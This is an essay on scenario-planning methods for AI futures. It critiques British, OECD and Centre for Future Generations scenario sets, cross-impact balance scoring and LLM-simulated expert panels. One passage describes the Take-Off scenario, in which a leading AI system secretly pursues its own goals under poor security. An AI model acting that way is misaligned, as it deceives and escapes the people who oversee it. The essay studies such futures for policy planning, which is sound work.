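| Progress Stalls | Doubles once, then stops growing | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
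| Progress Continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

In these scenarios, investment, public attitudes and government policy are possible causes of fast or slow progress. Progress might stall because of technical limits, a collapse in investment, public caution or regulation. A government could undo a stall that its own rules had caused, but it could do little about a technical limit. The Progress Stalls scenario covers both cases, so an official planning a response has to specify the cause. The set works better as a baseline for what AI might be able to do, which is what the OECD wanted.

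The 2026 British set is partly built the same way. The Government Office for Science groups its five scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and uses the other uncertainties to distinguish scenarios within a group. Progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two, and takes off in only one, called Take-Off. That scenario combines extremely capable AI with poor security and little cooperation, so an official can't use the set to examine what such AI would mean for Britain if it were secure.

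### Signs of a bad choice

Two axes that always move together give readers little more than one axis would. The 2026 British set comes close to this because, as the Government Office for Science admits, it generally assumes that higher capability brings higher adoption. The office adds that fewer workers might lose their jobs if adoption lagged behind capability, so one assumption links three of the set's six axes. The office's first set let capability and use differ more, with a scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI that had the highest possible score for capability and only 2 out of 5 for use.

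The World Economic Forum's axes have a similar problem, because workers' readiness depends on what they have to be ready for. Training that prepares them well for incremental progress could leave them badly prepared for exponential progress. To find such links, a team can take each pair of axes and try to describe a believable future for all four combinations of their ends. If it can describe only two, it should probably merge the axes.

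An axis can also combine several variables, which makes a middling score ambiguous. At the high end of the "use" axis in the first British set, AI is part of many daily routines, companies tell people when they are using it, and the public feels positive about it. At the low end, people use AI less, companies are opaque about it, and the public dislikes it. The axis has no clear place for a country where AI is everywhere and most people resent it. Nor is it clear whether Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 2 because few people used AI or because they disliked it.

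Splitting off labour displacement did not fully solve this, because the 2026 adoption axis still combines how widely people use AI with how much autonomy they give it. In Open Frontier, AI use is concentrated in digital industries, but the systems often have a lot of autonomy, and the scenario scores 3 on adoption. Augmented Growth scores 4 because use is much wider, although people stay involved in most tasks. A regulator worried about unsupervised AI might learn more from Open Frontier, despite its lower score.

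Definitions can also be too vague to score. The Forum's measure for workforce readiness is "AI literacy and adjacent skills", but it notes that no standard global measure of this exists, so two readers could put the same country in 2030 on opposite sides of the grid. Its measure for AI advancement is numerical, the average score of the five best models on MMMU, a test that combines text and images. But it isn't very useful because the starting value is already 84.2 out of 100. With less than 16 points left to gain, the score could look much the same whether progress was exponential or incremental.

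The Centre for Future Generations defines its terms far more precisely. For example, a safety agreement must be binding, restrict the most advanced AI and include at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, the European Union and China. Precise thresholds still need careful checking, however. The centre defines a narrow American lead as less than a year in one place and at least a year in another. The later definition is probably a slip, but anyone who used it to decide which combinations to remove would discard coherent futures.

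Precise definitions are useful partly because readers can see when they have gone out of date. In Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that take a person about four hours. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. By February 2026, when they published, the best systems could already complete 12-hour tasks about half the time, according to figures from the research group METR that the Government Office for Science cites. AI progress could still stall, but from a higher level than the one in the scenario.

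## Finding contradictions inside a scenario

Pairwise consistency checking, which tests outcomes two at a time, quickly shortens a long list of combinations. The shorter list's reliability depends on why the team rejected each pair.

### Impossible, implausible or irrelevant

Teams discard pairs of outcomes on three grounds, and each needs different evidence. A pair is logically impossible if its outcomes contradict each other by definition. For example, if one company is at least a year ahead of every rival, no rival can be six months behind it, and seeing this takes no knowledge of AI. A pair is implausible if both outcomes could hold but the team's beliefs about cause and effect make that very unlikely. A pair is irrelevant if it could easily happen but the team thinks studying it wouldn't help the people who will use the scenario set.

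Teams can easily mistake an implausible combination of trends for an impossible one. *Future of work in 2050*, a study that used trend scenarios, gives the example of a future in which people make more cashless payments and also use cash machines more, and calls the two trends mutually exclusive. But both could rise in a country where many people are opening their first bank account. The difference matters when a team revises its scenario set, because new evidence can make an implausible pair believable but not an impossible one.

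The study also lists three tests from Paul Schoemaker, a writer on scenario planning. A team should remove scenarios whose trends don't fit the same time frame, whose outcomes conflict, or which put major players in unlikely positions. Logic can settle some cases of the first two tests. The third can depend on a judgement about behaviour, such as whether a government would give up a lead it had paid for, and experts can reasonably disagree.

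### From 512 combinations to 210

The Centre for Future Generations used all three grounds to cut its 512 combinations of nine yes-or-no answers. It published four exclusions:

- A clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead over China and no international safety agreement. The centre assumes that these cannot all be true.
- An arms race between America and China without automated AI research. The centre thinks AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings.
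- No automated AI research and no method of aligning AI that is too capable for people to check. The centre considers alignment less critical if AI is less capable.
- Powerful models that anyone can download, without large-scale misuse. The centre left these futures out to concentrate on misuse, and "not because it is unlikely".

The exclusions about the front-runner and the arms race are based on consistency or plausibility. The other two are based on relevance, which is a value judgement about what readers need.

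The nine parameters fall into four groups, and no rule links one group to another, so the total number of surviving combinations is the product of the numbers that survive in each group.

| Parameters | All combinations | After the consistency and plausibility rules | After the relevance rules as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, alignment, arms race | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Front-runner, narrow American lead, safety agreement | 8 | 7 | 7 |
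| Downloadable models, guardrails against misuse | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Economically useful agents | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Product | 512 | 336 | 210 |

In the top row, the arms-race rule removes two of the eight combinations, leaving six. The alignment rule also applies to two, but the arms-race rule has already removed one of them, so five remain. The consistency and plausibility rules leave 6 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 336 combinations, and the relevance rules reduce these to 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

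The relevance rules removed 126 of the 302 discarded combinations, so about two-fifths were discarded for reasons unrelated to whether they could happen. The remaining 210 were still far too many to write up, so the centre relied on its later grouping step to reduce them to about ten stories.

Checking pairs of outcomes isn't always enough. The three outcomes in the front-runner rule conflict only when all three are combined, so a strictly pairwise check would have missed the problem. Checking every triplet as well would add 672 judgements to the 144 for pairs.

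The rule makes sense only if a narrow lead means less than a year, the first of the centre's two conflicting definitions. An American front-runner must be at least a year ahead of everybody, which is incompatible with a narrow lead under that definition.

Even with that definition, the rule excludes more than logic requires. If a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, America would have no lead, which counts as a lead of less than a year. The rule removes that future too, unless "narrow lead" means America must be ahead.

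The arms-race rule needs more argument than the centre gives it, because it removes a quarter of all the combinations based on one judgement about governments. By the centre's definition, an arms race requires America and China to have launched large projects, such as investments of more than $10 billion, to gain a decisive advantage from AI. Governments could launch such projects well before anybody automates AI research, because they hope to automate it.

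The alignment rule removes every future that has neither automated research nor a solution to alignment, so alignment is solved in every remaining future without automated research. Yet when the centre finished its work in April 2025, the world had neither automated research nor a solution to alignment. The centre probably meant that whether alignment is solved makes little difference if AI is less capable. If so, it could have merged the solved and unsolved versions of these futures instead of deleting the unsolved ones, and the total would still be 210.

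The code for the rule about downloadable models mistakenly contradicts the rule's wording. The wording excludes futures that have these models but no large-scale misuse. The code, "Powerful open-weight models = 1, Guardrails against misuse = 0", excludes futures that have these models and inadequate guardrails, which the centre wanted to keep. Either version removes one combination in four, so the total doesn't reveal the error, but anyone who copied the code into a spreadsheet would delete the futures with misuse and keep those without it. Changing the 0 to a 1 doesn't entirely fix the problem, because the centre defines guardrails as protections in closed models and biological design tools. Those protections could work well while criminals misused a model they had downloaded.

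### Scoring how outcomes affect each other

A pairwise check shows only whether two conditions can coexist. A scenario can pass for every pair and still be unlikely to last, because its own conditions push it towards a different one. For example, rapid AI progress doesn't contradict close cooperation between governments, but if cooperation tends to slow research and fast research tends to damage cooperation, one of them probably won't last.

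Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced cross-impact balance in 2006 to deal with such cases. Experts score how strongly each outcome of one uncertainty favours or hinders each outcome of another. *Exploring “big picture” scenarios for resilience in social–ecological systems*, a study of the Red River Basin, uses a scale from 1 for a weak influence to 3 for a strong one, with minus signs for hindrance and 0 for no direct influence. It is good practice for the scores for one outcome's influence on a set of alternatives to add up to zero, so that favouring one alternative counts against the rest.

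The experts score only direct influences. *Using cause-effect graphs to elicit expert knowledge for cross-impact balance analysis* explains why this helps. Earlier cross-impact methods, from the 1970s and early 1980s, required experts to estimate conditional and joint probabilities, so they had to know how the parts of a system affect each other and also work out what the whole network would produce. In cross-impact balance, arithmetic does the second job:

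1. Assume one outcome for each uncertainty. This is the scenario to test.
2. For every possible outcome of each uncertainty, add up the scores it receives from the outcomes assumed for all the other uncertainties.
3. Call the scenario consistent if every assumed outcome has a total at least as high as any of its alternatives. Ties are allowed.

The table illustrates this with an invented example that has three uncertainties. Each score counts in favor of the named outcome and equally against its opposite.

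| Assumed outcome | Effect on capability | Effect on adoption | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast capability | | High +2 | Weak +1 |
| Slow capability | | Low +2 | None |
| High adoption | Fast +1 | | None |
| Low adoption | Slow +1 | | None |
| Strong cooperation | Slow +2 | High +1 | |
| Weak cooperation | Fast +2 | Low +1 | |

Take the scenario with fast capability, high adoption and strong cooperation. Fast capability gets +1 from high adoption and −2 from strong cooperation, for a total of −1. Slow capability gets the reverse, +1. The assumed outcome has less support than its alternative, so the scenario fails. The totals for all eight scenarios are:

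| Capability, adoption, cooperation | Total for assumed capability | Total for assumed adoption | Total for assumed cooperation | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, high, weak | +3 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Fast, high, strong | −1 | +3 | −1 | No |
| Fast, low, weak | +1 | −1 | +1 | No |
| Fast, low, strong | −3 | −3 | −1 | No |
| Slow, high, weak | −3 | −3 | 0 | No |
| Slow, high, strong | +1 | −1 | 0 | No |
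| Slow, low, weak | −1 | +3 | 0 | No |
| Slow, low, strong | +3 | +1 | 0 | Yes |

No pair of outcomes here is impossible, so a pairwise check for contradictions would keep all eight scenarios. Cross-impact balance keeps two, and cooperation is strong in them only when AI is slow.

That result comes from the scores linking capability and cooperation. If the experts set those scores to zero in both directions, four scenarios are consistent: fast capability progress with high adoption, and slow progress with low adoption, each with either strong or weak cooperation. These include fast progress with strong cooperation, which either link alone would exclude. Anyone defending that future therefore has to dispute both the belief that cooperation slows AI and the belief that fast progress weakens cooperation.

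The British scenario Augmented Growth is rather like it, so experts who held the beliefs in this example would probably have rejected that scenario.

Small scores can matter as much as large ones. The slow, low, strong scenario passes only because strong and weak cooperation tie at zero. If the experts decided that slow capability favours weak cooperation by 1, this scenario would fail and no other slow scenario would replace it, so only one of the eight scenarios would be consistent. A team should therefore check how narrowly each scenario passes or fails, as well as which ones pass.

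"Inconsistent" has a special meaning in this method. Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, treat consistent scenarios as stable or self-reinforcing and inconsistent ones as likely to change. They illustrate this with population, income per person and education, each of which can be low, medium or high, making 27 scenarios. In a society with low population, high income and low education, the totals are −20 for low education, 7 for medium and 13 for high, so education would tend to improve.

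Schweizer and colleagues also replace poorly supported outcomes in each inconsistent scenario with better supported ones to see where it leads. If they update all three factors at once, 15 of the 27 scenarios lead to low population, high income and high education, 8 end up in a loop, and only one, the poverty trap itself, ends in high population, low income and low education. Under a different updating rule, 6 scenarios end in the trap and none end up in a loop. The same three scenarios are fully consistent under both rules, so the method is more reliable for finding stable futures than for describing how a society reaches them.

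This matters for AI scenario sets because most of them look only a few years ahead. An unstable combination could last three years, which is most of the time between now and 2030. A team that discards it as inconsistent may be removing the situation officials will have to deal with.

### A test of the climate panel's scenarios

Researchers have used cross-impact balance to check a set of greenhouse gas emissions scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. According to the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000, six modelling teams developed the 40 scenarios from four storylines (A1, A2, B1 and B2). The IPCC gave the scenarios no probabilities and called them all "equally valid".

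Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, tested whether the storylines were internally consistent by breaking each one into assumptions about separate factors and scoring how well those assumptions fit together. They then used the same method to construct and rank a very large number of other combinations. This let them check whether the set included inconsistent storylines and whether it left out consistent ones.

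Research for Vanessa Schweizer's doctorate found that the IPCC's four main storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and that the set contained too few futures with highly carbon-intensive development. In the *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, she explains that some of the scenarios described self-reinforcing trends while others described unstable transitions, so she concluded that they were not equally plausible accounts of the long term. The missing carbon-intensive futures were perfectly consistent and remained so when she changed the underlying judgements. Their emissions might have exceeded anything the IPCC had considered.

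The IPCC had already made fossil-fuel futures less prominent. Storyline A1 originally had one group of scenarios for a world that relied on coal and another for a world that relied on oil and gas. In March 2000, delegates meeting in Kathmandu to approve the summary for policymakers combined the two into a single "fossil intensive" group, as the IPCC records in a footnote. The scenarios stayed in the report, but people who read only the summary saw a single group.

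Schweizer points out that global emissions had recently been growing at the highest rates the IPCC considered. This only weakly supports her result, because a few years of growth can't settle what happens over a century, and a consistent scenario isn't necessarily a probable one. The evidence about coverage is stronger, because a systematic search found a dangerous kind of future that a group of experts had largely missed when they chose their storylines by intuition. Governments would have wanted to know about that future.

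The A1T scenarios, which have the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, became much more consistent when Schweizer assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence on the energy system. A good future may therefore look inconsistent only because the policy that would sustain it is missing. If a team builds a policy-off set, which leaves out government action, and then removes every unstable combination, it may discard futures that a government could bring about. She recommended including energy and emissions policy as explicit factors.

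Kemp-Benedict (2012) responded to the paper in *Telling better stories*, judging that cross-impact balance should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios, and more useful if combined with techniques that ensure diversity. Diversity matters because highly consistent scenarios can be nearly identical. A team that picks the top five scenarios ranked by consistency could end up with five slight variations on one future.

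### Asking a language model to be the experts

Scoring takes a lot of work. Fifteen uncertainties with three outcomes each produce over 14 million scenarios. A computer can handle that many, but somebody has to provide 1,890 scores first. In Ross and Ross (2026), *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a language model does the scoring for a study of Germany's energy transition to 2050.

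One model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, simulated all five experts, who covered policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. They were prompted to criticise one another and not to agree too quickly. For each item, they had to state their positions, argue, record any dissent and settle on one answer with reasons. They chose the 15 uncertainties and their outcomes this way, then gave every score a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

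Ross and Ross used those ratings to test how much the results depended on particular scores. They varied the scores at random over 10,000 simulated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the most confident judgements and 1.5 for the least confident. They also added random errors to the whole table to see how often a scenario stayed consistent. This is a good way to handle scenarios that pass by a tie, and a team with human experts could do the same.

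A second simulated panel of ten stakeholders, including industry, consumers and environmental groups, compared four candidate pathways and chose one. In this pathway, Germany approaches net-zero emissions with little use of hydrogen, climate policy tightens in 2045, and public acceptance falls by 2050. The changes in policy and acceptance came from independent random draws, because the panel had decided that both factors could shift between periods for reasons outside the scores, but most readers would assume that the strict policy caused a backlash. Ross and Ross warn that a pathway can pass the consistency test and still make a poor story, and recommend that people check the story before using it.

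Five characters played by one model share the same training, so their agreement on a score is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people who learned their subjects separately. Ross and Ross suggest using different models to play the experts, which would help if the models' errors differed. They didn't compare their panel with a human one. Their study shows that a model can complete the procedure and give a reason for each score, but it doesn't show that the scores are good.

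The speed is still valuable. Ross and Ross expect the method to produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, at almost no extra cost per run. A small team could use it to draft a table of scores, then spend its experts' limited time on the entries that change the result.

### Whether the scores only repeat prejudices

Formal checks can make opinion look like calculation. In the example with three uncertainties, an expert who believes that cooperation always slows AI will score fast progress and close cooperation as incompatible, and the calculated result will only repeat that belief.

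This is true of any single link, but less convincing for a whole table. Experts who score 1,890 influences separately can't easily foresee which scenarios will survive, so the result may surprise them, as the carbon-intensive futures might have surprised the IPCC's writers. However, a team that dislikes the result can cheat by adjusting the scores until a favourite future passes. Publishing the original scores alongside the revised ones would make this visible.

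The other reply is that everybody has prejudices about the future, and formal methods at least put them on record. The usual alternative is the workshop reasoning of intuitive logics. Lloyd and Schweizer (2014), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, describe the traditional methods of developing a scenario's logic as very subjective. They distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and conclude that scenario methods for climate assessments should satisfy all seven, because the climate system exists independently of anybody's opinion. That reasoning is less persuasive for the social half of a scenario. The climate will respond to emissions whatever people think, but both emissions and government cooperation over AI depend on choices people haven't made yet.

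Recording judgements is useful even if they aren't objective. Because the Centre for Future Generations published its rules, a reader can find the reversed code, question the arms-race assumption and recalculate the total. Without the published rules, a reader who disagreed with the final scenarios couldn't have identified which judgements to dispute.

But Ross and Ross kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, and few officials will search them for a doubtful score. A shorter list of the judgements that decide which scenarios survive would be more helpful. A table of scores also doesn't show what its makers left out. If they didn't include a public backlash against AI as an uncertainty, critics have no score to dispute.

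The evidence that cross-impact balance improves scenarios is limited. Schweizer and colleagues count more than 100 studies that have used it, which shows that researchers find it practical. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (2020), a review led by the method's inventor, Weimer-Jehle, examined 13 reports and sorted researchers' statements about the method into seven kinds of promise and seven kinds of challenge. The review relied on users' testimony and didn't test whether people who use the resulting scenarios make better decisions.

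Discarding a scenario is also riskier for some purposes, such as risk assessment. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that cross-impact analysis without probabilities is a problem there, because an estimate may be higher than the true risk but must not be lower. A consistency check labels a future unstable without measuring how unlikely it is, and an unstable future can do permanent damage before it ends. Teams working on AI accidents or conflict should keep a separate list of discarded combinations that would be disastrous, with the reason for discarding each, and remove a combination only if it is logically impossible.

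## Finding the value judgements in a scenario set

Discarding a future as irrelevant is a value judgement because the choice depends on what people think is good, harmful or important, as well as on evidence. A quick test for a value judgement is whether two people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about the choice.

Value judgements enter a set at several points, and a reader can look for them by asking seven questions:

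1. What did the makers want to find out, and for whom?
2. Whom did they consult, and at what stage?
3. Which futures did they leave out as irrelevant?
4. What do they count as a harm or a benefit?
5. Whose position do they describe?
6. What do the scenarios' names suggest?
7. Is any scenario good, and for whom?

The two British sets are good examples for this audit because the Government Office for Science explained many of its choices and reversed some of them between 2023 and 2026.

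### The question and the people consulted

The Government Office for Science wrote its first scenario set quickly, to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. A set written for a safety summit tends to focus on danger. The 2026 set had a broader purpose, as a baseline for long-term planning in every department. Both purposes are legitimate, but a Treasury official who used the 2023 set as a general survey of AI's prospects would have formed a more pessimistic view than the office intended.

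The Government Office for Science also changed its safety axis. In 2023 the axis covered, among other things, how well AI's behaviour "aligns to societal values". In 2026 the office renamed it "security" and defined it by whether AI stays under control, acts as intended and resists malicious use. Suppose an employer's recruitment system rejects older applicants, as the employer intends. The system does well by the 2026 definition but badly by the 2023 one. The office says it changed the axis titles for clarity, but the new definition makes this kind of harm harder to include. Biased decisions were listed as a risk in the 2023 key findings but don't appear in the 2026 ones.

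For the 2026 set, 13 departments and other government bodies took part in workshops, and the office lists 16 outside experts, including people from Google DeepMind and IBM. Nobody on the list represents a trade union. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits, isn't among the departments, although labour displacement is one of the six axes. Several of the experts study AI's effect on jobs, so the office didn't neglect the subject, but they may choose different details than people who fear losing their jobs or officials who would have to pay for unemployment.

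In 2023 the office also commissioned a small public engagement exercise. Participants discussed five scenarios that experts had already framed, so they could object to a scenario but had little say in which uncertainties mattered.

The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation from its expert group, to keep the group independent of commercial interests. This left out company researchers, who know what their employers are building. It also left other interests in place, because many of the centre's experts work for organisations, such as the AI Futures Project and Convergence Analysis, that study the dangers of advanced AI and have a stake in how seriously governments take them. The centre acknowledges that some perspectives may be underrepresented. It thanks Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, for contributing several experts,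 but its published list names nobody from there.

The expert groups also overlap. Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh advised both the centre and the British office, and Hobbs co-wrote the OECD's scenarios. Shared judgements about what matters in these sets are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the groups were independent.

### The policy-off rule and its strain

Both British sets are policy-off, meaning they assume government inaction so that officials can compare a world with a proposed law to one without it. This requires the writers to describe something they don't believe. In its 2023 report, the Government Office for Science called it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. The assumption is acceptable in a baseline, as long as readers remember that it isn't a forecast.

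Augmented Growth, the favourable scenario of 2026, fits the rule less well because its safety standards cover the Five Eyes nations. The Government Office for Science gives the scenario 5 out of 5 for security, the highest score in the set, and credits much of this to international standards. The best scenario is therefore good partly because of an agreement that Britain must have joined.

The background includes British actions other than the agreement. In Augmented Growth, AI has transformed public services and improved access to healthcare. The state runs most British healthcare, so the government must have approved and paid for those systems. Transformation Economy includes the same improvement, so the tension isn't limited to the favourable scenario.

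One could defend the office by reading the rule as barring major new interventions but allowing the ordinary running of hospitals, and by treating an agreement led by larger powers as part of the outside world. That narrow reading is sensible, but the office doesn't say exactly what the rule bars. It could fix the scenario by adding one sentence saying that the United States, the European Union and the other Five Eyes countries have agreed the standards and that Britain has yet to decide. Augmented Growth would probably stay almost as secure, because American companies build its leading systems, and officials could then test what joining would add.

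The rule also affects how Britain looks, because it restrains only the British government. The American government uses "a range of policy levers" to control its AI companies in Augmented Growth, and China nationalises its AI sector in Take-Off, while Britain mostly puts up with the results. Some of this helplessness comes from the rule and some may reflect how little influence a medium-sized country has, but a reader can't tell how much comes from each.

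### Leaving good futures out, then adding one

In 2023 the office left out largely favourable futures, partly because of the policy-off rule. Most of the experts it consulted thought governments would have to act to control AI's risks and secure its benefits. If they were right, a world without new policy would not turn out well.

Officials might want to test whether policy intervention is needed, but all five scenarios in the 2023 set imply that it is, because each contains serious problems for government to solve. The office also published a short vision of a positive future alongside the set, but this describes a goal rather than conditions in which a policy might be unnecessary.

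Augmented Growth fills that gap with a future in which unemployment holds steady and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. Many workers still lose skills, and some lower-skilled jobs become more demanding and less rewarding. Including this scenario lets a department ask whether an expensive retraining scheme would be wasted if the labour market adapted by itself. If the set contained only bad futures, caution would seem to have no downside.

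The office kept the total at five by merging two older scenarios into Take-Off. One of them, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, had scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety, and its most capable system was too general to evaluate fully. In Take-Off, capability is still 5 but security is 1, and the leading system is secretly pursuing its own goals. The new set therefore includes a good future with moderately advanced AI but no longer includes an uncertain one with extremely advanced AI, which makes it more balanced overall but less balanced at the top of the capability scale.

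### Futures left out as irrelevant

The Centre for Future Generations announced that it had left out futures with powerful downloadable models but no large-scale misuse. The first British set has a similar gap that the Government Office for Science didn't announce, but which shows up in the scores:

| 2023 scenario | Access to AI | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 |
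| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 |

In the scenario set, AI is unsafe wherever access is wide and fairly safe wherever a few companies control it. This link may rest on evidence the office had, or it may have come from the experts' vote. Either way, an official who used the set to decide whether to restrict open models would find restriction attractive in every scenario. The 2026 set partly breaks the pattern, because in Take-Off a few organisations control very unsafe AI, but it still has no scenario with both very wide access and good security.

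This matters to anyone who might benefit from open models. A government thinking of funding them to make its companies less dependent on American suppliers needs at least one scenario in which open models do little harm. The centre's reason for the omission is respectable if readers mainly want to prevent disasters, but poor if they have to weigh disasters against cheaper technology and wider competition.

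Users of a scenario set can exclude more scenarios themselves. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set, it took highly capable AI for granted. It kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped both scenarios in which progress slows. The department wanted to know how Britain could deploy advanced AI and capture its value. That is a reasonable priority, but a hospital that plans its staffing around AI could also suffer if the technology came late. The department interviewed clinicians, regulators and academics, among others. Patient experience was one of its headings for analysis, although its summary of the interviews doesn't mention patients.

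### Harms, viewpoints and names

The British charts contain an accidental value judgement. Each scenario has a six-pointed chart, which the Government Office for Science also describes in words for people who can't see it. Slow Burn, where few people lose their jobs, is "weak in Capability, Adoption and especially Displacement". Transformation Economy, where unemployment reaches recession levels, has "strong scores in Security and Displacement". The writers surely meant the shape of the chart, not that unemployment is good. But a bigger shape looks like a better result, and a high score is good for security and bad for jobs, so a hurried reader could easily be misled. "High" and "low" would be safer words than "strong" and "weak".

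Whether something counts as a harm often depends on whose position the writers describe. One of the main complaints in Transformation Economy is that profits go overseas. This matters a great deal to the British Treasury, but someone who has lost a job to AI may not care where the profits go. In two of its scenarios, the outlook to 2040 treats China or another adversary overtaking the United States as a danger. A South American government that buys cheap Chinese models might see that as ordinary competition.

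The office also says that its uncertainties don't explicitly focus on effects on society, and it invites users to develop subjects such as loneliness, inequality and job quality themselves. Departments that are short of time will probably use the existing material, and its scores don't directly cover any of those subjects.

The names changed more than the contents did:

| 2023 name | Closest 2026 name |
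|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off |

The name "AI Disappoints" reflects the disappointment of investors in the 2023 summary, but an office worker who kept a job might have been relieved. "Wild West" evokes the lawlessness of the American frontier, while "Open Frontier" evokes its opportunities, and the office says it gave the opportunities more space in the new version. "Transformation Economy" no longer mentions the workers who lose their jobs. "Take-Off" sounds appealing, although it is the most dangerous scenario in the set. An easy check is to hide the names, ask several people to suggest their own, and see whether a trade unionist and an investor choose similar ones.

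### What research on values has found

In *How Personal Judgment Influences Scenario Development*, Metzger, Rounsevell and colleagues (2010) studied what happens after a team has agreed on its assumptions. They noticed that European scenario studies tended to predict that farmers would abandon poor land if governments ended farm subsidies. But when New Zealand abolished its subsidies in 1984, farmers abandoned little marginal land. After a difficult start, they diversified and spent less on that land instead.

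A scenario set written for a European Commission project on rural areas includes one scenario in which governments intervene heavily and another in which they leave matters to the market. Each scenario has two versions, one that a supporter of its politics would expect and one that a detractor would. In the supporter's version of the market scenario, growth spreads to the countryside and little farmland falls out of use. In the detractor's version, investment goes to rich regions and farmers give up the poorest land. In the supporter's version of the intervention scenario, public investment brings jobs to rural areas, while in the detractor's version it raises taxes and prices until the rural economy stagnates.

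Metzger and colleagues call the gap between the two versions a "belief range", and the ranges for their two scenarios overlapped considerably. The overlap is a problem for ordinary scenario sets, which give each scenario only one outcome. Writers who favour intervention may pair the good outcome of the intervention scenario with the bad outcome of the market scenario, and readers will mistake the contrast for a finding about policy.

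The study shows that the problem exists but not how large it is. The researchers wrote all four versions themselves, drawing on two workshops with about 15 EU policymakers. They also concluded that bad outcomes seemed a greater risk in the market scenario because public spending cushions shocks, a conclusion that a supporter of free markets would call another personal judgement.

Values also affect which futures people think of. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts about AI's future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts human survival first and wants governments to halt or strictly limit the development of superintelligence. The investor Marc Andreessen puts growth first and treats regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms to marginalised groups, puts justice first and wants those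 groups to help decide what researchers build.

Each of them would probably choose different axes for a scenario set. DAIR, for example, insists that people can choose not to build a technology at all. No British scenario explores that choice, since even the lowest adoption score means that AI is in wide use. In Slow Burn, public opposition is one of the constraints on adoption, but a DAIR researcher might describe it as democracy working properly.

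Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts are deterministic, but that is too strong a word, since a warning that disaster will follow unless governments act leaves room for governments to act. They are more convincing when they argue that each text offers only one kind of remedy and treats the others as futile or harmful. They examined one manifesto for each movement, so the contrast is sharper than it would be among ordinary members. They also looked briefly at government policies and found similar assumptions, but they didn't trace how the ideas reached policymakers.

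### Ways to bring values into the open

Metzger and colleagues' procedure can be applied to AI. A team fixes the assumptions of a scenario, then asks people with opposing views what would follow. The table gives an invented example, in which anyone can download powerful models:

| | Supporter of open models | Critic of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Security | More people find and fix flaws, so defenders keep up | Attackers strip out safeguards faster than defenders can respond |
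| Economy | Small firms adapt cheap models and share in the profits | Cloud companies that run the models keep most of the profits |
| Independence | Countries rely less on American companies | Countries rely on whoever supplies the best free models |

The British scenario Open Frontier resembles the critic's column on security, the supporter's column on the economy, and a mix of both on independence. The mixture may well be right, but comparing it with the two columns shows that the office chose it and that the starting assumptions didn't require it.

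Causal layered analysis, developed by the futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah, is a method for finding beliefs so familiar that nobody argues about them. It separates an account of the future into four layers: the headline events, their causes, the worldview that makes those causes seem natural, and the underlying myth or metaphor. In Transformation Economy, the headline is recession-level unemployment, and the cause is that firms find AI cheaper than staff. The worldview is that people earn their living through work. The office comes close to stating the myth when it describes a social contract in which people contribute labour "in exchange for resources". A team that started from a different myth, such as work as a burden that machines could lift, would write a different story about the same technology.

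Vector's *Deconstructing the myths and stories we tell ourselves about the future* (2023) describes a master's project that used this method in climate adaptation work for Ljungby, a municipality in southern Sweden. It argues that scenarios that leave such myths unchallenged tend to reproduce the status quo and obstruct fundamental change. This gives people who want fundamental change a reason to use the method, but people who are content with present arrangements can also use it to find out what they are defending.

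Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff's method, strategic assumption surfacing and testing, starts from a proposed policy. The organisers group people with similar views, so that the groups differ as much as possible. Each group lists everyone who could affect the policy and writes down what must be true of them for the policy to work. For a retraining scheme, that might include displaced accountants wanting to become carers, and care homes wanting to hire them. The groups rate each assumption by importance and certainty, then debate the important but doubtful ones, which are good candidates for a scenario set's uncertainties.

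The people who use a scenario set have assumptions as well. In *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution*, Lang and Ramírez (2024) use the term "ghost scenario" for the future that an organisation assumes in its strategy without examining it. In their example, engineers had designed British railway track for air temperatures of up to 27°C. The design relied on the climate staying the same, whether or not anyone explicitly believed it would. When temperatures passed 40°C in July 2022, rails bent and operators cancelled trains.

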